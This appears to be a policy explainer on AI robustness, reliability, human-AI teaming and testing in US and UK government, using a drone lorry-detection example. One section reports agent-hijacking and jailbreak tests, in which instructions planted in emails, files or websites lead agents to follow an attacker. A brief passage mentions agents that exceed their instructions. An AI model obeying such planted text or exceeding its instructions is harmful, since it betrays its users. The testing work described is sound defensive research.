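# Robust and Reliable AI, Human-AI Teaming and Standards-Led Testing in US and UK Government Policy

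## What the two governments are asking for, and why

The US and UK governments are adopting AI in defence and civilian administration under much the same conditions. They want the systems to be robust and reliable, to work well for the people who use them, and to be tested by recognised methods before anyone depends on them.

The two governments set these conditions because officials have to decide whether to depend on AI models whose failures are hard to predict. An official who buys a lorry can draw on a century of experience of how lorries fail. An AI model learns its task from examples, and it can handle thousands of cases correctly and then fail on one that looks no harder to a person. Its makers often cannot predict which one. In *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the example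 of a defence analyst who uses a language model to follow fast-moving events abroad and will do the job worse if the model is unreliable. The stakes are higher with weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can foresee AI choosing targets, but he told a conference in Tampa that people must have confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

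### The Commission of 2021

In the United States, the demands came together in 2021 in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to advise on AI and national security. The chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* opens with a warning that if AI systems kept failing to work as designed, commanders would not use them, Congress would stop funding them and the public would turn against them. The Commission therefore argued for testing as a way to get AI into use, and later American policy has kept that emphasis.

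The Commission asked for robust and reliable AI because the systems of the day, many of which recognised objects in images or sorted data into classes, were brittle. They worked well on familiar material but broke down near the limits of their competence, and nobody knew precisely where those limits lay. An enemy could also attack them. The Commission wanted more research money for security and robustness. It also wanted engineers to design the surrounding system to limit the damage from any one bad component, with components that check incoming and outgoing data, a monitor that catches anomalies, and aggressive stress tests. It suggested labelling each system with the narrow task it was designed and tested for, and testing it again whenever a department moved it to another setting.

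Teaming was on the list because people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. The Commission admitted that agencies had trouble measuring how well a person and an AI system perform together, and deciding how much information to give an operator without overloading them. It was also unclear when control should pass between the person and the system. The Commission proposed a long research programme that would run experiments with the people who would use the systems.

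The third reason was the limits of traditional testing. An engineer can often trace a requirement for conventional software to the lines of code that fulfil it, but a trained model has no such lines, so a tester has to infer its behaviour from a sample of cases. The Commission concluded that traditional methods could not give agencies the assurance they needed and that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness. It also concluded that the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War) should test continuously rather than once. The Commission gave the job of supplying standards, performance measures and tools to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. NIST publishes methods and guidance but has no general power to enforce them.

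The Commission took the phrase "justified confidence" in the chapter's title from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on assurance for systems and software, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Justified confidence needs evidence that would persuade a careful person who knew how the tester had gathered it, whereas a good sales demonstration can produce confidence alone. Under the standard, the more somebody depends on a system, the stronger the grounds have to be. A result that is good enough for a tool that sorts office mail may therefore be far too weak for one that selects targets, even if both tools score the same. The Commission offered no formula for the threshold and left those in charge to judge how much confidence was enough in the given circumstance.

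### The terms, in one example

Suppose an army buys a program that looks for lorries in drone photographs and marks them for a human analyst, who decides what to report. Producing and judging evidence about such a program is called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

*Testing* generates data under stated conditions. The army runs the program on 1,000 new photographs, each containing one lorry, and the program finds 960 of the lorries. The 40 misses are false negatives; a barn marked as a lorry would be a false positive. *Evaluation* compares the result with a criterion, which should be set beforehand. If the criterion was at least 950 lorries found, the program passes.

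*Verification* means checking whether the program meets its specification. If the specification calls for finding 95 per cent of lorries in daylight photographs of desert, and the 1,000 photographs fit that description, the program passes. *Validation* means checking whether the program meets the need the army bought it for. The same program may pass verification but fail validation for a unit that is going to northern forest in winter, or one that has to tell ammunition lorries from milk lorries.

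*Reliability* means performing as required, consistently, under the conditions the system was designed for. A reliable program is about as good at finding lorries in the thousandth desert photograph as in the first. *Robustness* means keeping up performance when conditions change, such as when there is fog, a dirty lens, a new camera, or an enemy who paints lorry roofs with a pattern that the program mistakes for sand. The *operating envelope* is the stated range of tasks and conditions within which testers have shown the program to work, in this example daylight and desert.

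The program and the analyst form a *human-AI team*, and the measure of its performance is their joint result. Many defence documents call this arrangement human-machine teaming. An analyst who looks only at marked photographs will miss the same 40 lorries as the program. An analyst who distrusts the program and rechecks all 1,000 photographs may catch most of the 40, but the program saves no time. The program's own score of 96 per cent is the same in both cases. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which is reliance that matches how well the system performs in the case at hand.

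A *standard* is a document, agreed by consensus through an open process, that sets out terms, requirements or methods. For the drone program, it might specify how to choose test photographs and whether a half-hidden lorry counts, so that two suppliers who both advertise 96 per cent mean the same thing. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts them. Much government guidance on AI is also voluntary. For example, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions.

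### The American line to the 2026 memorandum

Two years after the Commission reported, the Biden White House still listed much of the Commission's programme as unfinished research. The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) named what makes a human-AI team succeed, and how to measure its performance, as open research areas. It also called for better ways to test, validate and verify AI systems. The systems were changing by then, and the plan discussed foundation models, which developers train on very large bodies of data and buyers adapt to many tasks. It noted their tendency to "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact. Such models fit badly with the Commission's label for a narrow task, because they can be used for many.

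The second Trump administration discarded much of its predecessor's AI policy but kept the interest in testing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed an "evaluations ecosystem", roughly a supply of good tests and organisations able to run them. Reynolds welcomed this and argued that universities and think tanks should help write the tests, because AI companies and government agencies each have a stake in the results. He also conceded that such tests are not a complete solution.

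The plan gave work to NIST and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST that tests advanced models. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* shows that the unit has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

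President Trump set out the current US demands for AI in defence and intelligence on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, national security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and their checks must include test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

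The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness means that a system maintains its performance as circumstances vary, even "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability concerns shaping a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability concerns monitoring a system and correcting it. None of the four definitions includes a numerical threshold. A drone program that finds 60 per cent of lorries would count as reliable if its specification required only 60, so calling a system reliable is not very informative without its specification. The definition of robustness, by contrast, extends beyond the intended conditions without a stated limit, and no finite set of tests can cover every condition outside them.

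Under the White House memorandum, the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised TEVV methods for national security AI. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them. The memorandum also provides for a national security AI test range, if funding is available. It has no provision specifically on human-AI teams. The closest provisions are an order for a curriculum that teaches staff the capabilities and limits of AI, and the rule that commanders remain accountable for its use.

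Assurance has a second meaning in the same pillar. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system on which the armed forces depend without the government's approval. This requirement settles who controls a system but adds no evidence that the system works. It followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its model in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any purpose it deemed lawful.

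Readers of the memorandum disagreed about its direction. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thought it supported constitutional rights only in words. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought it showed the administration growing warier of advanced models. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, saw a real shift in who does the testing. The Biden administration had sent advanced models to NIST for voluntary tests, whereas the new policy builds testing capacity inside the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, and his main doubt was whether this White House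 would carry out its own policy. On testing, the wording supports Horowitz's view, since the Commission could have written most of it in 2021. Nguyen's point matters more for anyone trying to judge the results, because an agency under orders to adopt AI quickly will also decide whether the AI is good enough.

### The British line

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) made similar demands a year after the Commission, in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). It aimed to earn trust for the safety and reliability of its AI, and it made human-machine teaming the default way of adopting the technology. It reasoned that machines process large amounts of data quickly while people weigh incomplete information in the light of values, so combining them has a "multiplier effect". The MOD was more optimistic than the Commission, which had treated a well-functioning team as something still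 to be achieved. The strategy supports AI's promise with one field trial, a May 2021 exercise in Estonia in which soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning planning tool. The MOD reported that the tool cut planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's, but it gave no figures for either. The trial therefore shows that soldiers could use the tool in the field, but gives little evidence of how far to rely on it.

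The MOD wanted new testing methods for much the same reason as the Commission: it can be hard to explain how an AI system reached a decision. It promised a framework for testing and certifying AI-enabled systems that would cover the human part of the team as well as the machine. Testing would continue throughout a system's life, since a system may go on learning after deployment. The MOD would keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar rule in British safety practice under which those responsible keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The MOD also wanted to field some algorithms within hours, and acknowledged that it had to balance speed and safety. Each quick update changes the system that was tested, so earlier results may no longer apply. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*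 later set out the department's detailed rules.

Civilian policy in Britain relies on standards and assurance. The technology trade body techUK, in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, defines assurance as the way to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". The then Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) how a market of independent checkers might grow. Public bodies have also received a risk management toolkit that lists technical robustness as one of nine categories of risk. The law firm TLT (2026) read the toolkit as further evidence that ministers prefer practical tools to prescriptive AI-specific laws.

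Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, the department behind much of this, in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI) all moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. AI regulation went to the enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. AISI, the British body that tests advanced models, depends on the goodwill of their makers because it has no legal power to demand access, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

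### Common words, separate rules

The two countries use similar terms, but their rules have less in common. The abbreviation is TEV&V in British papers and TEVV in American ones, and officials in both countries speak of robust systems, teaming and assurance. But an American security official may use "assurance" to mean that a supplier cannot switch the system off, while a British civil servant may use it to mean a report from an independent firm. The documents also differ in force. NSPM-11 is an order from the President to national security agencies, which an outsider cannot enforce in court, and civilian agencies follow separate guidance from the White House budget office. The British strategy is a statement of policy with no legal force. The MOD said it would share the burden of maintaining specialised test facilities with allies, but NSPM-11 contains no commitment to accept an ally's test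 results. A company that sold the lorry-finding program to both armies therefore could not assume that a pass in one country would be accepted in the other.

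## How robustness and reliability are measured

The American and British definitions of reliability contain no numbers, so testers have to supply them. Testers usually start with a failure rate, the share of trials in which a system does something other than what it should. The program that looks for lorries in drone photographs missed 40 lorries out of 1,000, so its measured failure rate is 4 per cent. Another 1,000 photographs of the same desert might produce 35 misses, or 47. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts for this chance variation, runs from about 3 to 5.4 per cent. The army in the example would accept up to 50 misses in 1,000, so the program passed, but its true failure rate could still be slightly above 5 per cent.

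The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The supplier could reduce misses by setting the program to mark anything vaguely rectangular, but the analyst would then have to check many false alarms, such as barns. A miss rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

### What a test without failures can prove

A system with a perfect test score can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible failure rate, at the conventional 95 per cent level, is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication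 in a series of operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out a rate above about 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

By the same formula, an army that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

The formula holds for independent trials, a condition that Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The trials must also represent the work the system will do. Both conditions are easy to break. If a drone takes 3,000 photographs of one convoy in ten minutes, the light, camera and lorries hardly change, so the set may be equivalent to only a handful of independent trials. The photographs also would not represent other roads or weather.

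This kind of counting cannot verify very demanding targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Demonstrating that by trial alone would require one aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe. Aviation regulators can also rely on other evidence, including a requirement that flight-critical software run deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same behaviour. Testers of trained models have less evidence of this kind. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends complementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of checking what a system can do.

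Counting failures also treats them as equal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common pattern in which most of an AI system's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues try to capture this with a safety score. They multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, counting a serious one as 1 and a moderate one as 0.5, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits moderate violations in 2 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits serious violations in 1 per cent. An official might accept the first agent and reject the second. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide rare catastrophic failures.

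### Long tasks and repeated runs

An AI agent is a model joined to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Small error rates compound quickly over those steps. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes about 36 per cent of 50-step tasks without error (0.98^50). To complete 95 per cent of them without error, it would need to get 99.9 per cent of steps right.

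The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice and repair a mistake, and so do better than the formula implies, or it may misread the request at the start and make every later step useless. The calculation shows why an agent should not be judged by its success on single steps, but it cannot replace a test of the whole task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the agent's entire course of action as well as the final result.

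Whole-task scores can mislead too, because the same agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Take two agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time. The steady one always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two. The erratic one has an 80 per cent chance at every task on every attempt. Five runs of each task pull them apart:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
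|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Researchers call the "at least one" measure pass@k and the "all" measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of five attempts, but a benefits office that lets an agent decide claims should use pass^k, since each claimant gets one run. The bottom row shows a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if its success rate on every task is 50%.

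Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two established benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, but the agents still often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Over the period, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

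The result supports testing agents more than once, but the flat trend and the small models' good results may partly reflect how outcome consistency is scored. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, and if it improves enough to succeed half the time, its score on those tasks falls to zero. Most of the models were also already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures in the overall score, so they had little room to improve on them.

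The τ-bench evidence is also limited. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26. Each task is therefore worth almost 4 percentage points. The group found that all the models scored higher on accuracy with the faulty tasks removed. The models also looked less overconfident, since a wrong answer key marks confident right answers as errors. More generally, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who marks them. A three-point lead on a small benchmark therefore gives a buyer very little evidence that one agent is better than another.

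### Ordinary changes in the input

To measure robustness, a tester runs the same tasks under normal and changed conditions and compares the scores. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy under changed conditions by the normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. If haze reduces the lorry program's accuracy from 96 per cent to 72 per cent, its robustness to haze is 0.75. Readers also need the original score, because a program that finds only 30 per cent of lorries in any weather would get a 1.

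To test its agents, the Princeton group made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 per cent, changed data formats and tool names, and had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction. Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats. Paraphrases caused more trouble, though how much varied considerably between models. This weakness matters because members of the public will not all phrase a request as the tester did. The good results on faults and formats are limited evidence of reliability, because the group tested only a small part of what can change in a real office.

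### The operating envelope

Fog and paraphrases are variations on familiar tasks. A department makes a bigger change when it moves a system to a setting outside its operating envelope, such as from desert to northern forest. Test scores from inside the envelope are then a poor guide to performance, however high or numerous they are.

The reason is that the lorry program learned whatever patterns separated lorries from everything else in its training photographs, and in a desert those could include tyre tracks in the sand. A program that relies on the shape of the vehicle and one that relies on the tracks might both find 96 per cent of lorries in the desert, and testing on more desert photographs might never reveal the difference. On a tarmac road through a forest, only the program that relies on shape would keep working. The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so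 it does not cover the forest road.

The Department of Defense guidebook makes much the same point about trained models in general. It says that testers are less able to generalise from particular tests because of factors such as the models' sensitivity to small changes in input, the complex ways their output depends on training data, and their very large number of parameters. It also says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

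Even within an envelope, it is hard to test every combination of conditions. If the lorry program's performance depends on seven conditions, such as altitude, sun angle and dust, and the tester divides each into five levels, there are 78,125 combinations. Running 3,000 clean trials of each would take about 234 million photographs. Testers therefore have to sample, and they can miss a combination in which the program performs badly, even if the envelope looks well tested.

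*What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, one of a set of British defence guidance cards prepared with Dstl, the MOD's science laboratory, describes robustness as handling situations outside the intended design "without failing catastrophically". A companion card, *Measuring Robustness*, suggests fallbacks such as switching to a predefined safe mode or passing the problem to a human operator. This standard is more modest than the definition in NSPM-11, which requires performance to hold up, and it is easier to test. For example, a tester can give the lorry program forest photographs and check whether it flags them as unfamiliar, without needing it to find the lorries.

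### Deliberate attack

Reliability is harder to measure when an enemy can choose the program's inputs. A failure rate of one in a million is reassuring if photographs arrive at random, but much less so if an enemy can search for a pattern that fools the program and paint it on every lorry.

NIST's main contribution here is a vocabulary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a publication also known as AI 100-2, set out a taxonomy of attacks and defences to give later standards a common language. Its keywords include four broad kinds of attack:

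- *Evasion* alters the input to a finished system so that it makes a mistake, as with the painted roof.
- *Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, for example by slipping wrongly labelled photographs into a supplier's collection.
- A *privacy breach* extracts information that the owner meant to keep private, such as details of the training photographs.
- *Abuse* turns a system to purposes its owner did not intend.

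*Adversarial Machine Learning* also classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it doesn't set a pass mark. An attacker who has a copy of the model can try millions of inputs in private, while one who sees only a drone overhead has to guess. A claim that a system is "robust to evasion" is therefore incomplete unless the tester states what the attacker knew and could do.

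The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, thinks that most of the military evidence assumes an unrealistically strong attacker. DARPA notes that researchers have tricked AI systems mostly in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so their results may not carry over to a battlefield. Much of the earlier research on robustness dealt with natural changes in conditions, according to DARPA's *SABER*. That leaves a gap in the evidence a commander would most want, on how well a realistic enemy could attack a system already in the field. When DARPA announced its plans, it knew of no organisation reported to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses under operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities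 of artificial intelligence*.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is DARPA's attempt to fill the gap. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their faults, and to equip it to assess autonomous ground and air systems. The red team may also attack the systems around a model, for instance by tampering with the environment in which the model runs. The programme concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things. Language models are out of scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). An army could therefore learn a lot from SABER about the lorry program, but much less about a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports.

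### How often models obey the wrong instructions

For agents built on language models, the best public figures come from CAISI. It tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads while working. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

In January 2025 CAISI showed how much test results depend on the tester's effort. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public simulation of office, travel, messaging and banking work. In the office setting, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others, and the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks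 also worked in the other three settings.

Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Across five malicious tasks, the average rose from 57 per cent with a single attempt to 80 per cent when CAISI allowed 25. An attack with just a 10 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 93 per cent of the time, so some combinations of attack and task must have failed almost always. The average therefore doesn't describe individual combinations well. CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately, partly for this reason and partly because a stray email does less damage than stolen files.

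NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, was CAISI's first major comparison between countries. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the advanced American models to follow malicious instructions. This ratio does not show how often either group followed them, since 12 per cent against 1 and 60 per cent against 5 would both produce it. CAISI also measured jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

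Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as showing that reliance on foreign AI is dangerous, which might make a reader question CAISI's neutrality. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) offers some reassurance, because its results gave less support to that claim. It examined another Chinese model with a private test set of simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, picked the most effective for each malicious task and each route of attack, and tested those on new cases. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models in the test (models whose files anyone can download) but not as long as the American closed models. This ranking is tentative because the tailored search covered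 only one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs.

The comparison is also partly between products and bare models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their makers' extra safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. It acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might produce different results. The figures are a fair guide for a department choosing between those two ways of using AI, but weaker evidence that American developers train more robust models.

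CAISI and AISI helped analyse a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 advanced models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once, although some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the reverse. A test made up of attacks that worked on less robust models will therefore overstate the robustness of a stronger one, so GLM-5.2's clean record against public attacks may make it look more robust than it is.

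### Who decides what is good enough

None of these measurements includes a pass mark. Under the MOD's principle, its AI systems must be "suitably reliable" and perform "within acceptable performance parameters", so somebody has to decide what is suitable and acceptable. The guidance cards are meant to help project teams discuss this, but they do not replace the formal process in JSP 936.

*Measuring Reliability*, the card on thresholds, bases the required level of reliability on the consequences of failure, so a system may need to meet a much higher standard in combat than in training. It advises teams to check what testing was judged appropriate for similar projects in the use case library in Part 2 of JSP 936. Its firmest rule is that an AI system that replaces people or an established method must be at least as reliable as what it replaces.

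This is a sensible minimum, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. The MOD would first have to measure how many lorries its analysts miss on the same photographs. If miss rates are about 4 per cent, testing the analyst and the program on 1,000 photographs each cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 2 percentage points. Equal miss rates can also hide different risks. Ten tired analysts will tend to miss different lorries, whereas ten copies of one program will probably all miss the same one, and an enemy who discovers which lorry they miss can exploit that weakness again.

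The right threshold also depends on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into real use. They also warn that developers can game such scores, and that a good score should be necessary for deployment but never sufficient.

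Testers cannot compare a failure rate with a threshold until someone decides what counts as a failure, and in some work people disagree about that. CSIS researchers have tested language models on foreign policy decisions, which often have no agreed right answer, and found that models differ in how readily they favour escalation. A tester can count how often a model recommends escalation, but whether a given recommendation was a mistake is a political and military judgement.

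The choice of threshold also determines how many trials a test needs. Tightening it from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the minimum from about 300 trials without a failure to about 3,000, so a team short of time or money has a reason to judge the lower standard suitable. The MOD's principle calls for regular review of the parameters, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context, so a team may have to repeat the trials.

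## What human-AI teaming requires and how it is tested

Testing the lorry program alone covers only part of what the army will use, because the analyst decides what to report. A correct mark from the program is useless if the analyst ignores it, and a false alarm does harm only if the analyst believes it. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testers have examined the performance and reliability of the technical product but not how it fits in with its operators.

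Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict when a very complex model will be wrong. They would keep standalone tests for cheap screening and test systems close to deployment with real participants. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so they suggest that developers could share test platforms and use AI models that imitate people for early trials. They concede that these imitations probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, so a good score with simulated analysts is weak evidence that a system will work well with tired analysts on a night shift.

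The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems similarly states that testers can assess the person and the machine separately with largely familiar methods, but that ways of measuring the quality of the team are still incomplete.

### The design decisions

Designers start by dividing the work between the analyst and the program. The analyst could look at every photograph, with the program's marks as a guide, or only at the marked ones. The second arrangement saves more time but leaves the program's misses uncorrected. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires an analysis of this division for every mode and level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain in control of the system's effects and answerable for them, so that there is no "accountability gap".

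Designers then choose what the system shows the person. The program could draw a box around a lorry, add a probability, or warn that the photograph looks unlike its training data. Extra information takes time to read, and it can backfire. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines an invented system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its advice takes too long to understand, a controller may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. The same defect can therefore make one controller rely on the system too little and another too much, and telling controllers to trust the system more would help only the first.

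Explanations are a common remedy for inappropriate reliance on AI advice, but the evidence that they work is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Several common types of explanation had no clear effect on whether people relied on the advice appropriately, and neither did showing people the AI's uncertainty.

In some teams, control also passes back and forth between the person and the AI. The Department of Defense gives the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area. Designers have to decide whether the two share the area or split it, whether the split can change during the mission, and which of them can change it. The timing and method of each handover affect the result. A person who takes over a sector has to know what the sensor has already searched, and may have to find out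 over a poor radio link. To test such a handover, a trial has to include changes of control and link failures.

The person also needs enough time to intervene. If an analyst takes 20 seconds to check a photograph and the program marks one every five seconds, the analyst can check only a quarter of them and has to accept the rest unchecked. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, calls this problem "nominal human control". The person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and may be blamed for results they could not influence. Testers can look for this problem by running the system at operational speed and recording how often the chance to intervene passes before the person has decided.

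Training comes last in this order, but it depends on all the earlier choices. The Ministry of Defence wants training to help users calibrate their trust under different conditions, and to include unusual cases that put the team under stress and force it to return to older ways of working. Where the people and the AI learn from each other's behaviour, the department requires separate assurance for each team, which is demanding because one team's good result is weak evidence of how another will perform.

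### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 distinguishes what project teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Its chapter on human/AI teams applies to office software as well as weapons, and it counts maintainers and people affected by a system as users.

Project teams must follow a recognised human-centred design method throughout the system's life. They must identify the users and their needs, write requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in testing, including after the AI is retrained. For military equipment, they must also follow the department's existing human factors process, although, according to a footnote, the documents behind it do not specifically address AI. The training needs analysis, which covers calibrated trust, is recommended but not mandatory.

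The chapter sets no acceptance criteria of its own and gives no measure of calibrated trust. A project team could therefore set and meet a criterion for how easily users can read the screen, but still know little about whether users notice the program's mistakes.

The wider policy in JSP 936 is based on "context-appropriate human involvement", which the MOD intends to keep people in meaningful control. For each agreed use of a system, the project must state where people are involved and who is responsible and accountable, and must review this if the use changes. Involvement could mean approving each target or, for a system that has to shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, deciding in advance where, when and at what the system may fire.

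This flexibility avoids pointless rules, such as making an operator press a button without time to think. It also makes inadequate involvement harder to prove, because the MOD sets no general minimum. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the MOD's science laboratory but do not speak for the department, offer something more testable. They use six dimensions of control developed by a NATO team:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
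- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

Each is a matter of degree. An operator might understand a system well and have the authority to stop it, but have only two seconds to do so.

### The Pentagon's human-systems tests

The American guidance is more specific about tests. The Department of Defense guidebook summarises a framework in which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists 13 things to examine. The office arranges them by the stages of the "OODA loop", a model of military decision-making in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts.

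| Stage | Concept | Recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | See whether users can predict the system's behaviour |
| | Boundary awareness | See whether users know the system's limitations |
| | Situational awareness | Measure it by more than users' own reports |
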